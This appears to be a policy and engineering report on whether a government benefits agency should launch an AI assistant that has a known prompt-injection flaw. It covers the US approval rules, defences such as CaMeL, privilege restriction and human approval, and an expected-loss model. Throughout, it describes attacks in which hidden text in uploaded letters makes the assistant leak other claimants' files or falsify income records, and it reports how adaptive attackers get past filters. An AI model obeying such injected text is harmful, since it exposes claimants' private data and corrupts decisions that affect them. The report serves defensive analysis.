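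FedRAMP requires providers to label a vulnerability as accepted if they have not fully mitigated or remediated it within 192 days of evaluating it, or if they know that they will not. They must explain the label to the agencies that use the service. Providers must also estimate when they will next reduce the risk from other vulnerabilities, but not from accepted ones. An agency may therefore learn that its provider has accepted a prompt injection vulnerability without learning when, or whether, the provider expects to make progress on it.

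When a vendor labels a vulnerability "accepted", it does not accept the risk on the agency's behalf. FedRAMP advises agencies to review accepted vulnerabilities rated above N2 and, if they keep using a service that puts their systems at risk, to add those vulnerabilities to their own plans of action.

### The White House memorandum on AI

The rules for AI itself are in OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which officials usually call M-25-21. OMB issued it in April 2025 to replace a Biden administration memorandum, and it remains in force. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, was still advising agencies on which uses need the extra safeguards.

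Those safeguards apply to high-impact AI, which OMB defines as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as privacy, health, safety and access to government services. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if an agency uses its output as a principal basis for judging applications for critical federal benefits, deciding whether people remain eligible or detecting fraud. An official who decides that such a system is not high-impact must put the reasons in writing and notify the agency's Chief AI Officer, who is responsible for the agency's use of AI and can revisit the decision at any time.

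Whether an AI system counts as high-impact depends largely on the words "principal basis". OMB's presumption also covers hiring, yet the Office of Personnel Management concluded that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably falls outside the category. The benefits agency might argue that its caseworkers make the decisions and the assistant only prepares the file. This would be plausible if caseworkers read the payslips themselves. But if they normally rely on the income figure the assistant entered, that figure is a principal basis for the decision. OMB notes that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

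For high-impact AI, an agency must follow these minimum practices:

- Test the AI before deployment and prepare plans to mitigate the risks. An agency that cannot inspect a vendor's model can test it by sending it queries and observing the results.
- Complete an AI impact assessment and keep it up to date.
- Monitor the AI for changes in performance and security and for harm to the public.
- Train the people who operate it.
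- Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm.
- Give people affected by its decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
- Let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate.

The impact assessment is the main record of the decision. It covers the AI's purpose and expected benefits compared with the existing process, the quality of its data, its costs, and how using or not using it might affect privacy and civil rights. Someone at the agency who did not work on the AI must review the assessment and point out any concerns or gaps. The agency adds the reviewer's comments and shows them to the official deciding whether to accept the risk, who must sign the assessment.

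The reviewer cannot veto the decision. OMB also wants agencies to let trained officials accept risk at "the lowest appropriate level", preferably officials who are responsible for the programme's results. At the benefits agency, this could be the director of claims, who understands how a leaked address can harm a claimant. But the director may have promised ministers or Congress the assistant by January, and the reviewer may be a colleague who works nearby. How much the review restrains officials depends on how freely the reviewer can object.

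OMB gave agencies a year, until April 2026, to document that they follow the practices. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely discontinue the AI functionality, but it can keep the rest of the system running. For example, it could disable the assistant, keep the website where claimants upload documents, and send the documents to caseworkers.

### Pilots and waivers

OMB exempts a pilot from the minimum practices if it meets four conditions. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration. The Chief AI Officer must certify it, and the agency must keep a central record of the certification. Where possible, people who may interact with the AI must get enough notice to choose whether to take part. The agency must still follow the minimum practices where practicable.

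The benefits agency could run the assistant in one office for three months under this exemption, with a paper form for claimants who prefer not to use it. OMB sets no maximum number of users or months, so the agency would have to justify calling the pilot "limited". A claimant at that office could still upload the same letter, and if the assistant can open every case file in the country, it could leak any of them. To limit the damage, the agency would also have to restrict which files the assistant can open.

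Outside a pilot, an agency needs a waiver to skip a minimum practice. Only the Chief AI Officer can grant one, in coordination with other relevant officials, and OMB forbids the officer to delegate the responsibility downwards. The waiver must concern a specific AI application or component. The officer must also make a written determination, based on a risk assessment of that system and its context, that following the requirement would do one of two things:

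- increase risks to safety or rights overall; or
- create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations.

The Chief AI Officer must certify each year that the waiver is still valid and can revoke it at any time. Within 30 days of granting or revoking a waiver, the officer must report its scope, justification and supporting evidence to OMB. The officer must also keep a central record of waivers and reassess them if conditions change significantly. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the waiver process carries over from the earlier memorandum and adds a duty to disclose waivers publicly.

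A launch date alone would be poor grounds for a waiver. If the benefits agency wanted to skip its remaining tests to launch in January, it would have to show that testing would make people less safe overall or seriously obstruct its work. That would be hard to show while caseworkers are still processing claims by hand. The case would be stronger after a hurricane, if claims rose to ten times the usual number and people were going without food while they waited. Even then, the Chief AI Officer would have to explain why the testing requirement in particular was the obstacle.

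### Does an unfixable flaw need a waiver?

OMB does not directly address the case where an agency has followed every practice and still has a vulnerability it cannot remove. Suppose the benefits agency has tested the assistant, planned its mitigations, recorded the flaw in the impact assessment, shown the reviewer's comments to the responsible official and obtained a signature. It has also arranged monitoring, training, oversight, appeals and feedback. None of the practices requires a system to be free of known vulnerabilities, so the Chief AI Officer has no unmet requirement to waive.

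However, OMB also tells agencies in the memorandum's overview to "cease the use of the AI" if "proper risk mitigation is not possible". OMB does not explain what counts as proper mitigation, and the sentence can be read in two ways.

On the permissive reading, the sentence summarises the detailed rules in the appendix, and an agency that follows the minimum practices has mitigated the risk properly. The previous sentence says the agency must suspend AI that performs poorly until the AI complies with the memorandum. The agency would then have to stop using AI permanently only if it can never comply. OMB also says safeguards should be proportionate to the risk, and it asks an official to sign for the remaining risk. It would have little reason to ask for that signature if agencies had to stop using AI whenever any risk remained.

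On the strict reading, the sentence separately limits how much risk an agency may take. Testing a flaw, recording it and signing off on it do not mitigate it. If its protections do not reduce the risk enough, the agency must stop using the system, even if its paperwork is complete. The Chief AI Officer could not waive this duty, because the power to waive covers only the requirements in the memorandum's section on high-impact AI, and the sentence is outside that section.

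The strict reading is closer to the wording, since OMB wrote "risk mitigation" where it could have written "compliance". Even under that reading, an agency may launch with a flaw that nobody can fix if its protections are good enough, because the rule requires mitigation, not remediation. The two readings differ when the protections fail. If the benefits agency's testers got past its database restriction and the agency had no replacement, an official could still sign under the permissive reading but not under the strict one.

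The agency can satisfy both readings by explaining in the impact assessment why it considers its mitigations proper. It would need to name the attacks they stop, those they do not, and the harm that remains possible. OMB could end the uncertainty by defining "proper". A claimant probably could not use the memorandum to force a decision on what it means, because OMB notes that it creates no rights for the public.

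### Why one approval does not replace the other

OMB keeps the acceptance of AI risk separate from the authorization to operate, and an agency with high-impact AI needs both.

| | Authorization to operate | Acceptance of AI risk under M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The information system | The functions that rely on high-impact AI |
| Who signs | The authorizing official (at CMS, the chief information officer) | An accountable official at the lowest appropriate level |
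| Main evidence | Assessment report and plan of action | AI impact assessment, including the independent review |
| Without it | The system may not operate | The agency may not use the AI, unless a pilot exemption or waiver applies |

Attacks on the benefits assistant can fall on either side of this division. OMB counts deliberate manipulation of an AI system among the risks of using AI, so a letter that lowers a claimant's recorded income clearly belongs in the AI decision. But OMB's definition of those risks excludes the privacy, security and confidentiality of the data a model takes in, so a letter that extracts a stranger's file is more obviously a matter for the authorizing official. The impact assessment must still cover effects on privacy.

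The chief information officer and the director of claims may each assume the other has dealt with the problem. The chief information officer might see the model's behaviour as the claims department's responsibility, while the director of claims might see any attack as the responsibility of security staff. If both receive the same test results, neither can later claim not to have known about them.

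### National security systems and the Defense Department

Neither OMB's memorandum nor CISA's directive applies to national security systems, a legal category that includes many military and intelligence systems. OMB also exempts the intelligence agencies from the minimum practices but encourages them to follow the practices anyway. Other policies govern AI in these areas, including a presidential memorandum of June 2026. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes that memorandum as a push for closer partnerships with AI companies and better protection of their models.

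The Defense Department as a whole is not exempt from OMB's rules. If it used AI to decide the pay of its civilian staff, for example, the rules could apply as they would in any other department. The department also has its own AI cybersecurity guide, which predates its January 2026 strategy calling for faster adoption. It describes the guide as advice and best practice, and lets each part of the department decide how much risk to tolerate within existing policy. Every system still needs a valid authorization before it starts operating.

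Of these American rules, DoD's cover launching with an unfixed flaw most directly. Staff scan the software and equipment that support the model. If they find a high or critical weakness, they must fix it and test the model again, because a security change can affect how the model works. If they cannot fix it before deployment, the authorizing official can either refuse to authorize the system or justify the deployment in the plan of action and describe the remaining risks.

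This passage covers weaknesses that scans find in the surrounding software, and a scan may not reveal that a model obeys instructions in a letter it reads. But DoD also wants the results of tests of the model itself in the package sent to the authorizing official, so the same choice would arise. DoD warns elsewhere that adapting the rules to a particular system does not entitle anyone to accept "unmanageable risks". It does not define the phrase, so the official has to decide which risks are unmanageable, much as OMB's wording leaves officials to decide which mitigation is "proper".

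DoD requires an authorization to operate for the equipment and software that host an AI model. The model itself needs only a security assessment, which staff add to the host system's file. Putting a new model into an approved system will usually not require a new authorization, although the authorizing official can insist on one. This makes it easier to install a safer model quickly, but a model with new weaknesses could also enter service under its predecessor's approval unless somebody repeats the attack tests.

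DoD does not hold authorizing officials responsible for how well a model performs, but it expects them to consider the model's test results when they judge the risk. In certain cases, these officials may even accept the risk of running an AI system without security monitoring, if they document the reasons and obtain an exception to policy. Such an exception would be hard to defend for a system with a known, unfixed vulnerability, because the department might not notice if someone exploited it.

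### Britain and Australia

Australia's process resembles the American one. The Australian Signals Directorate's Information Security Manual requires a system's owner to obtain authorisation from an authorising officer, who decides whether the security risks of operating the system are acceptable. The officer can approve the system, restrict its use or refuse authorisation. For most systems below top secret, the authorising officer is the organisation's chief information security officer or a delegate, so Australia permits the delegation that CMS prohibits.

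The British government relies less on a single approval before launch. Its Secure by Design principles tell departments to make a senior person responsible for each digital service's security risks, and to manage those risks for as long as the service runs. This suits a flaw like prompt injection, whose risk changes with each new model and attack. But without a fixed point at which someone must sign or refuse, a department could end up running the assistant with a known flaw by default, unless the responsible person makes and records a deliberate decision.

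## Which protections can reduce a risk that cannot be removed?

The benefits agency has to assume that its model will sometimes follow instructions in a hostile letter. It can still make these attacks succeed less often, limit the damage when they do succeed, and detect them sooner. David C advises designers to focus on limiting what the system can do, because attackers can reword hostile text in endless ways. He recommends deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary software that applies the same rule whatever the letter says.

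### Making attacks succeed less often

An agency can put a filter in front of the model, or choose a model that its vendor has trained to resist injected instructions. Nasr and colleagues showed that filters do badly against well-resourced attackers who adapt. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used an attacker with far fewer resources, a program that rewrote hostile text with a language model and was told only whether each attempt had worked. A claimant who uploads letters and reads the replies could learn about as much.

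PIGuard, one of the filters tested, blocked every attack from a fixed list when it protected an assistant running on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. Once the program adapted its attacks, 28.0% of them succeeded.

Filters also block text that the assistant needs. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes 60 tasks in which a model has to follow a helpful instruction it finds along the way, such as a login prompt on a checkout page. With PIGuard or another filter, ProtectAI, the share of tasks completed fell to nearly zero. Benefits letters contain many such instructions, such as a landlord's request to pay the rent into a new account, which may be genuine or fraudulent. If the filter blocks every such letter, caseworkers will have to handle them all.

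Training the model takes away less of its function, though it can make the model refuse more often. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks), compared several added defences for command-line agents. Only the specially trained MetaSecAlign models measurably improved security. But Nasr and colleagues broke MetaSecAlign, among other defences, so an agency can't rely on training to cap the damage.

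The agency can also give the model a narrower job. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user's request left the model to choose its action based on the text. "Find the net income on this payslip" is therefore a safer instruction than "deal with this letter", and the agency loses nothing by using it if it only wants the income.

### Lowering the model's privileges

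To limit the damage, David C suggests giving a language model no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. He takes this rule from an exchange on X between Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection.

Restricting the assistant to one claimant's file follows this rule. A claimant who logs in to the agency's website can see only their own file, so the assistant should connect to the database with the claimant's access rights. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) suggests the same restriction for a shop's chatbot, so that one customer can't return another's order.

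The idea comes from operating systems. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) traces it to a design in which one program does the sensitive work, and user-facing programs can reach it only through a narrow interface. An attacker who takes over one of the user-facing programs gains little.

The rule is harder to apply when the person who uploads a letter did not write it. Suppose a claimant uploads a letter from a landlord, who has no right to see the claim. If the assistant reads the letter with the claimant's rights and can send email, hidden text in the letter could make it send the claimant's medical records to the landlord. Under a strict version of the rule, the assistant would have only the landlord's rights, which are none. It could still copy the rent from the letter, but it could not look anything up or choose where to send a reply. Even a looser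 version, which gives the assistant the claimant's rights, would stop it from checking a partner's file when a couple's claims affect each other.

The agency also has to lower the privileges early enough. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof about agents that fix their plan before they read anything untrusted. It shows that an injected instruction can't leak anything the agent would not have disclosed anyway if, by the first untrusted read, software has permanently removed every tool the instruction could use. If the software removes the tools only after the read, the model can act on the hostile text before they are gone.

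The proof assumes that each injected instruction triggers only one action and that the secret data does not affect when the model obeys. It covers an attacker who sees the agent's messages but not their timing. It also covers only leaks, so it does not rule out a letter causing the assistant to lower a recorded income. As Dongol notes, a system that blocks every action would pass, so the agency has to test separately whether the assistant still does its job.

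### Planning before reading

Taking away tools is awkward if the assistant needs them after it has read the letter. CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, lets the system keep its tools but prevents the letter from choosing which ones it uses. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for rented AI models, describes its main parts. At the benefits agency, CaMeL would work like this:

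1. A privileged model sees only the agency's request, such as "process this payslip for claim 4471". It writes a short program that opens file 4471, finds the income on the payslip, records it and drafts a reply.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time.
3. When a step involves reading the payslip, the interpreter gives it to a quarantined model, which has no tools. That model returns a value, such as the net income.
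4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from and who may see it. Before it uses a tool, it checks that the agency's policy allows that tool to receive those values.

Hidden text on the payslip can't add a step that opens file 9920, because the privileged model finished the program without seeing the payslip. The hidden text can still make the quarantined model return the wrong income.

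CaMeL's developers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks such as paying bills and answering workplace messages. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No attack of the kind CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded. Its models also processed and generated almost three times as much text, which makes it more expensive to run.

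CaMeL was not designed to stop attacks that only change text, such as a hidden line that makes a summary misleading. It can also leak information indirectly, as its developers showed. For example, an attacker may learn something private from whether the program stops with an error.

### What later tests found

CaMeL's loss of seven percentage points would probably be larger in less predictable work. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks required the agent to change its plan after it had started. All of their own tasks require this, and CaMeL completed far fewer of them than an undefended agent did. According to *From Models to Services*, this is because CaMeL cannot express a task whose steps depend on the content of untrusted text.

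This matters less to the benefits agency than to someone who wants an agent to run errands. Caseworkers take much the same steps for every payslip, so the agency's programmers could write the plan themselves and do without the privileged model. But if a letter shows that a claimant has moved in with a partner, the claim may need steps that nobody planned, and the assistant would have to pass the claim to a caseworker.

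An agency that builds only part of such a design may not get its protection. *INFUSE* also tested a simplified control based on CaMeL and one based on Progent, a system that checks each use of a tool against a list of rules. Neither clearly reduced successful attacks on command-line agents. *INFUSE* limits this finding to its own adaptations, which left out much of CaMeL.

Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security company that builds tools of this type, warn that most tests of such controls have used only fixed lists of attacks. They attacked the real Progent with a text written specifically to get around it:

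| | No protection | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent withstood the attack, but it stopped the agent from completing many of its tasks, and the protected system called a language model about fifteen times as often as the unprotected one. The test used a small model and a single handwritten attack, which may have been weak. Ma and colleagues provide some further evidence that Progent resists attacks. Of five defences that had stopped nearly all fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini, Progent was the only one against which their automated attacker made no progress.

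Removing an outside check can make an agent both more useful and less safe. *CapLite* (2026) reports that, in tests of a defence for small models, agents completed 5.6 percentage points more tasks without the check, but 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. An agency could easily see the extra completed tasks as an improvement, because it would notice them every day and the attacks only rarely.

### Six designs and what they cost

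Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs based on the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger a harmful action once a model has read it. CaMeL is an example of the fifth, code-then-execute. The table applies all six to the benefits assistant.

| Design | How the assistant would work | What an attacker could still do | What the assistant would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Get it to pick the wrong action | Reading documents and answering unexpected questions |
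| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its steps before it opens the letter | Change the content of a step, such as the wording of the reply | Adding a step because of something in the letter |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a number or a yes or no, which software combines | Falsify the answer for that document | Noticing that one document explains another |
| Dual LLM | One model uses tools, and another reads the letter and stores values that the first cannot see | Falsify a stored value, which may then appear in a reply | Choosing steps based on the stored values |
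| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the letter | Falsify the values that the program uses | Handling claims that do not fit the program |
| Context minimization | Software turns a typed question into a search, then deletes the question before the model writes its answer | Influence the search | Tailoring the answer to details in the question |

In several of these designs, the attacker can do little more than lie about their own case. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that in a system that sorts invoices, hidden text might get a file accepted as an invoice, but so would a fake invoice. Similarly, a claimant who wants the agency to record a lower income could forge a payslip. Hidden text is harder to catch afterwards, though, because the payslip may be genuine and look right to a caseworker who checks it. The agency would need to compare the recorded income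 with another source, such as the employer's tax returns.

### Asking a person to approve

The agency could also have a caseworker approve each important action before the assistant takes it. If the office receives 2,000 letters a day and each approval takes a minute, this would use about 33 hours of staff time every day. If one letter in 10,000 is hostile, the caseworkers would see one a week, and people stop reading closely when almost everything they check is harmless.

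Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded staff may approve unsafe actions. Even careful reviewers can miss an attack, since a model can hide stolen data in an email using invisible characters. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, cite earlier research on "confirmation fatigue", in which people who see too many prompts approve them without thinking, but did not measure the effect themselves. The benefits agency could measure it by adding its own hostile letters to the queue and counting how many the caseworkers catch.

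The designs that restrict the model also make approval more practical, because they require it less often. Kolluri and colleagues note that these designs have cut the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents complete by up to 30%, but that such comparisons don't count the approvals saved. An ordinary agent running on OpenAI's o3-mini needed about 48 approvals across the tasks it completed. Microsoft's FIDES, which requests approval only when an action breaks its rules on untrusted or private data, needed about 19 and completed a similar share of tasks. These figures assume that the person never approves an attack.

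Approval also protects better when it covers the exact action. In Dongol's example, a user named Alice approves a reply to an email. If her approval only lets the assistant send one message, a hostile email can make it send her private data instead of her reply. If she approves the exact wording, the software blocks every other message. A caseworker should therefore approve the full reply and its recipient, or the old and new figures when the assistant changes an income record.

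Kolluri and colleagues suggest asking people to approve a source once instead of approving each action that follows from it. If a trustworthy email contains ten tasks, the person approves once instead of ten times. This would be risky for the benefits agency, because a caseworker who approves a scanned page cannot see white text on it. The screen would have to show the text that the model receives.

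### Noticing an attack sooner

Logging can shorten an attack, though it does not prevent one. NSA and its partners recommend recording a system's inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, and setting automatic alerts. They also advise watching for frequent or repetitive inputs, which may come from an automated attack.

David C suggests looking for failed attempts to use a tool, because an attacker will probably need several tries to get the wording right. This works best when the assistant's privileges are restricted. If the assistant can open any file, a request for a stranger's file succeeds and looks like routine work, whereas a request that the database blocks can trigger an alert. A person still has to investigate the alert, since the letter may come from a social worker who innocently asked the agency to look at a brother's file.

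Some attacks would produce no such warning. An attacker can practise on the same commercial model elsewhere and upload only the version that works. The database also would not refuse a change made by a letter that lowers the claimant's own recorded income. David C and NSA give no measurements of how many attacks their advice would catch. Logging keeps all of the assistant's functions, but someone has to read the alerts, and the agency has to protect the logs as a second collection of claimants' letters.

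### Releasing the system in stages

In a staged release, an organisation starts with a few users and low-stakes cases, checks the results closely, and relaxes the checks as evidence accumulates. Utah took this approach in October 2026, when it let an AI system from Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne. The pilot shows how to set conditions for each stage, although Utah was not responding to a known vulnerability.

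The stakes are fairly low. As Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports, the system prescribes only treatments that patients put on their skin, for mild to moderate acne, and refers severe or complex cases to a doctor. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's account of the three stages:

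1. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
2. For up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself, and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week. This lasts at least eight weeks.
3. After that, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system has passed to a doctor.

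The company must meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with the doctors and no serious adverse events, and get written approval from the state before moving to the next stage. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with the company runs for twelve months and requires a plan to monitor and minimise identified and potential risks. It states that Utah is not endorsing the technology.

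Utah had already used stages in a pilot that lets an AI system from another company, Doctronic, renew existing prescriptions. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, doctors review the first 250 patients' cases as they happen and the next 1,000 afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended. The sample was small and the doctors worked for Doctronic, but a 95% target measured the same way would have kept the system in its first stage.

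Small stages can reveal common problems but not rare ones. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. With 500 patients, that upper limit falls to about 0.6%.

These calculations don't work for attacks, because an attacker can wait. Suppose the benefits agency copied Utah's third stage and reviewed a random 10% of cases. A single tampered file would have a 90% chance of escaping review. If a fraud ring tampered with 20 files, caseworkers would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of reviewing at least one, but they would still have to recognise the tampering. A first stage without incidents may only mean that nobody has attacked yet. Before each expansion, the agency should have its testers attack the assistant again and also check how it handled ordinary claims.

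Staging delays the gains from using the assistant. During the first stage, caseworkers check everything the assistant does, so it saves them little work, and claimants outside the pilot have to wait longer to get the faster service.

### A protected version of the benefits assistant

The agency can combine several of these protections. It might process each payslip in the following way:

1. Software turns the upload into an image and extracts only the text that is visible in it. This removes white text, but the software may misread poor scans.
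2. A model with no tools reads the text and fills in fixed fields, such as employer, pay date and net income. It ignores anything that does not fit a field, including a note explaining that the month's pay was unusual.
3. Ordinary software opens the claimant's own file with the claimant's access rights. It compares the new income with earlier payslips and flags large changes.
4. A caseworker sees the payslip beside the old and new figures and approves the exact change. The file is no longer updated instantly.
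5. Software sends a standard reply. Claimants with questions have to contact a caseworker, because the assistant no longer writes replies of its own.

The testers' letter would fail at the first step. If an attacker put the same instruction in visible small print, the model might follow it, but it could not open another file or write to anyone. The attacker could still try to get a false income into their own file, but the figure would have to look plausible to both the software and the caseworker.

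If the agency can add only one protection, it should restrict database access. This stops the leak that the testers demonstrated, and most claims need little of the access that is removed. With the full set of protections, the assistant only reads documents. That may still save caseworkers a lot of typing, but the agency could also ask claimants to type the figures into an online form, which isn't vulnerable to prompt injection because it doesn't use a model.

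## How can the agency compare launching, restricting and waiting?

The original benefits assistant can leak files, and the protected version does less of the work. To choose between launching one of them and waiting, the agency has to weigh each option's benefit against its expected harm. It can start with a rough calculation in dollars per month. Most of the inputs will be guesses, but the calculation will show which ones matter most.

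### When launching before a fix pays

The calculation needs four inputs:

- *B* is the monthly benefit over the existing process, after running costs. For the assistant, it includes the staff time saved and the value to claimants of faster payments.
- *r* is the number of attack campaigns per month. A campaign is everything one attacker or group tries before succeeding or giving up.
- *q* is the chance that a campaign succeeds.
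- *L* is the average loss from a successful campaign, including harm to claimants as well as the agency's own costs.

On average, *r* × *q* campaigns succeed each month, so the expected monthly loss is *r* × *q* × *L*.

Suppose a fix will arrive in *T* months. If the agency launches now, each month until then it gains *B* and loses an average of *r* × *q* × *L*. If it waits, it gains and loses nothing. Once the fix arrives, the two options are the same. Launching now is therefore worth *T* × (*B* − *r* × *q* × *L*) more than waiting, so it is better only when *B* is greater than *r* × *q* × *L*. A longer wait for the fix increases the difference between the options but does not change which one is better.

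This assumes that launching costs the same on either date. It also requires *L* to include harm that continues after the fix, since a violent former partner who has learned an address will still know it.

The chance *q* depends on how often a single attempt works and how many attempts the attacker makes. If *n* independent attempts each succeed with probability *p*, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so *q* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the same formula as for repeated attempts on a benchmark.

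### The benefits assistant in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the assistant is worth $400,000 a month, and a new campaign begins every two months on average, so *r* is 0.5. Each hostile letter has a 1% chance of working, an attacker sends 100 of them, and a successful campaign costs $2 million. Then:

- *q* = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%
- expected monthly loss = 0.5 × 0.634 × $2,000,000, or about $634,000

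The assistant fails the test by $234,000 a month, even though each hostile letter has only a 1% chance of succeeding. The agency could improve the result by stopping attackers after 10 attempts, or by restricting what the assistant can reach to reduce the loss from a successful attack to $500,000.

| Version | Chance that a campaign succeeds | Expected monthly loss | Benefit minus loss | Break-even campaigns per month |
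|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added protection | 63% | $634,000 | −$234,000 | 0.32 |
| Attackers stopped after 10 attempts | 9.6% | $96,000 | $304,000 | 2.1 |
| Loss limited to $500,000 | 63% | $158,000 | $242,000 | 1.3 |
| Both protections | 9.6% | $24,000 | $376,000 | 8.4 |

The last column shows the number of campaigns a month, *B* ÷ (*q* × *L*), at which the expected loss equals the benefit. Without protection, the assistant stops being worthwhile if attackers average more than about one campaign every three months. With the limit of 10 attempts, it remains worthwhile up to an average of about two campaigns a month.

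The table optimistically assumes that the protections don't reduce the benefit. A limit on attempts, for example, could lock out a claimant who keeps uploading a blurred payslip. But the expected loss with that limit is $96,000, so the agency could lose about three-quarters of the $400,000 benefit and still do better than by not launching.

Enforcing the limit may be harder than paying for it. The agency has to recognise hostile attempts and link those made by the same person, and an attacker with ten accounts can still make 100 attempts.

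The version with the 10-attempt limit passes the test, but it still has about a 44% chance of at least one successful attack in its first year if campaigns arrive at random at the assumed rate.

### What waiting can bring

If no fix is coming and the agency will learn nothing new, waiting has no value. In six months the agency will face the same choice, and claimants will have gone without the assistant's help.

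Waiting for a better model can be worthwhile because it may lower *p*. With the invented figures and no added protection, the assistant breaks even when *q* is 40%. For 100 attempts, *p* would have to fall from 1% to about 0.5%. The agency could require a new model to reach 0.5% or lower in the agency's tests before launch.

Waiting looks worse if a protected version already passes. The version with the 10-attempt limit is worth $304,000 a month, so waiting three months for a better model would cost about $913,000. The agency could instead launch the protected version now and install the new model when it arrives, provided that the contract allows the change and staff repeat the tests.

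An agency cannot learn how often people will attack its system while the system is switched off. Other agencies' experience may help, but otherwise it needs a pilot. If it sees no campaigns in three months, the true rate could still be as high as one a month, at the 95% confidence level. It would need more than nine months without a campaign to show that the rate is below 0.32 a month, the break-even point without protection, but only about six weeks to show that it is below 2.1 a month, the break-even point with the 10-attempt limit. These periods assume that staff notice every campaign, and that attackers are as interested in one office as they would be in the whole country.

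If no fix is expected, the agency has to choose between restricting the assistant, redesigning it and abandoning it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a version that only summarises documents for caseworkers brings a benefit of $150,000 a month and would lose $100,000 in a successful attack. With 100 attempts per campaign, its expected monthly loss is about $32,000, leaving a net benefit of $118,000. If a redesign would cost $800,000 and bring a net benefit of $250,000 a month, the extra $132,000 a month would cover its cost after about six months of use. The agency can run the restricted version while programmers work on the redesign.

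If every version loses more than it gains, the agency should abandon the project. It should ignore the money it has already spent on the assistant, which it can't recover by either launching or abandoning the project.

### Where the calculation can go wrong

The formula for *q* assumes that attempts are independent, but measured attack rates contradict this, so *q* can be too high or too low. Suppose one attacker in ten finds a type of letter that works 10% of the time, and the other nine have no chance. A test that averaged over single attempts would still measure a 1% success rate. But only about 10% of campaigns would succeed within 100 attempts, so the expected monthly loss would be $100,000 and the unprotected assistant would pass. Stopping attackers after 10 attempts would then save only about $35,000 a month, because attackers who find such a letter usually succeed by then.

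Now suppose attackers learn from the replies, so that each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding for the first ten letters and a 5% chance after that. About 99% of campaigns would succeed, and the expected loss would be $991,000. The same 1% success rate on a single attempt can therefore lead to opposite decisions, so the agency should measure *q* directly, with testers who persist and adapt.

The number of campaigns is even harder to estimate, and it can jump when someone publishes a working attack. OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security, accounts for this in a draft scoring system for AI agents. It multiplies part of a flaw's score by 0.50 if nobody has reported a working attack, by 0.97 if a demonstration exists, and by 1.00 if attackers are already using it. OWASP treats a demonstration as almost as serious as an attack because prompt injections are usually ordinary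 language that anyone can copy, and because AI systems can turn a description of a flaw into a working attack. These multipliers are judgements, not measured rates, but they suggest that the agency should not assume a low *r* just because nobody has attacked yet. If a published letter raised *r* from 0.5 to 3, the version with the 10-attempt limit would lose about $574,000 a month and no longer be worth running.

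Publication also changes *q*, because an attacker with a letter that works needs only one attempt, so the limit of 10 attempts gives no protection. If the agency does not block the letter, almost every campaign succeeds. At the original rate of 0.5 campaigns a month, the expected loss for the version that limits attempts rises from $96,000 to $1 million, compared with $250,000 for the version that limits the loss per attack. The table's ranking, which puts limiting attempts first, therefore holds only while each attacker has to find a new attack.

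The risk is greater when several agencies use the same model with similar instructions. A letter that exploits one agency's system may work on all the others, so their losses could come in the same week. Even an agency that has estimated its own risk correctly may then find that the vendor and security contractors it was counting on are busy helping the others.

An average can also obscure rare but very large losses. An average loss of $2 million could mean that every successful attack costs about that much, or that 99 in 100 cost $1 million and one costs $101 million, perhaps because the attacker copied every case file in the country. In the second case, the agency could run the assistant for years, see only $1 million losses and wrongly conclude that it had overestimated the danger.

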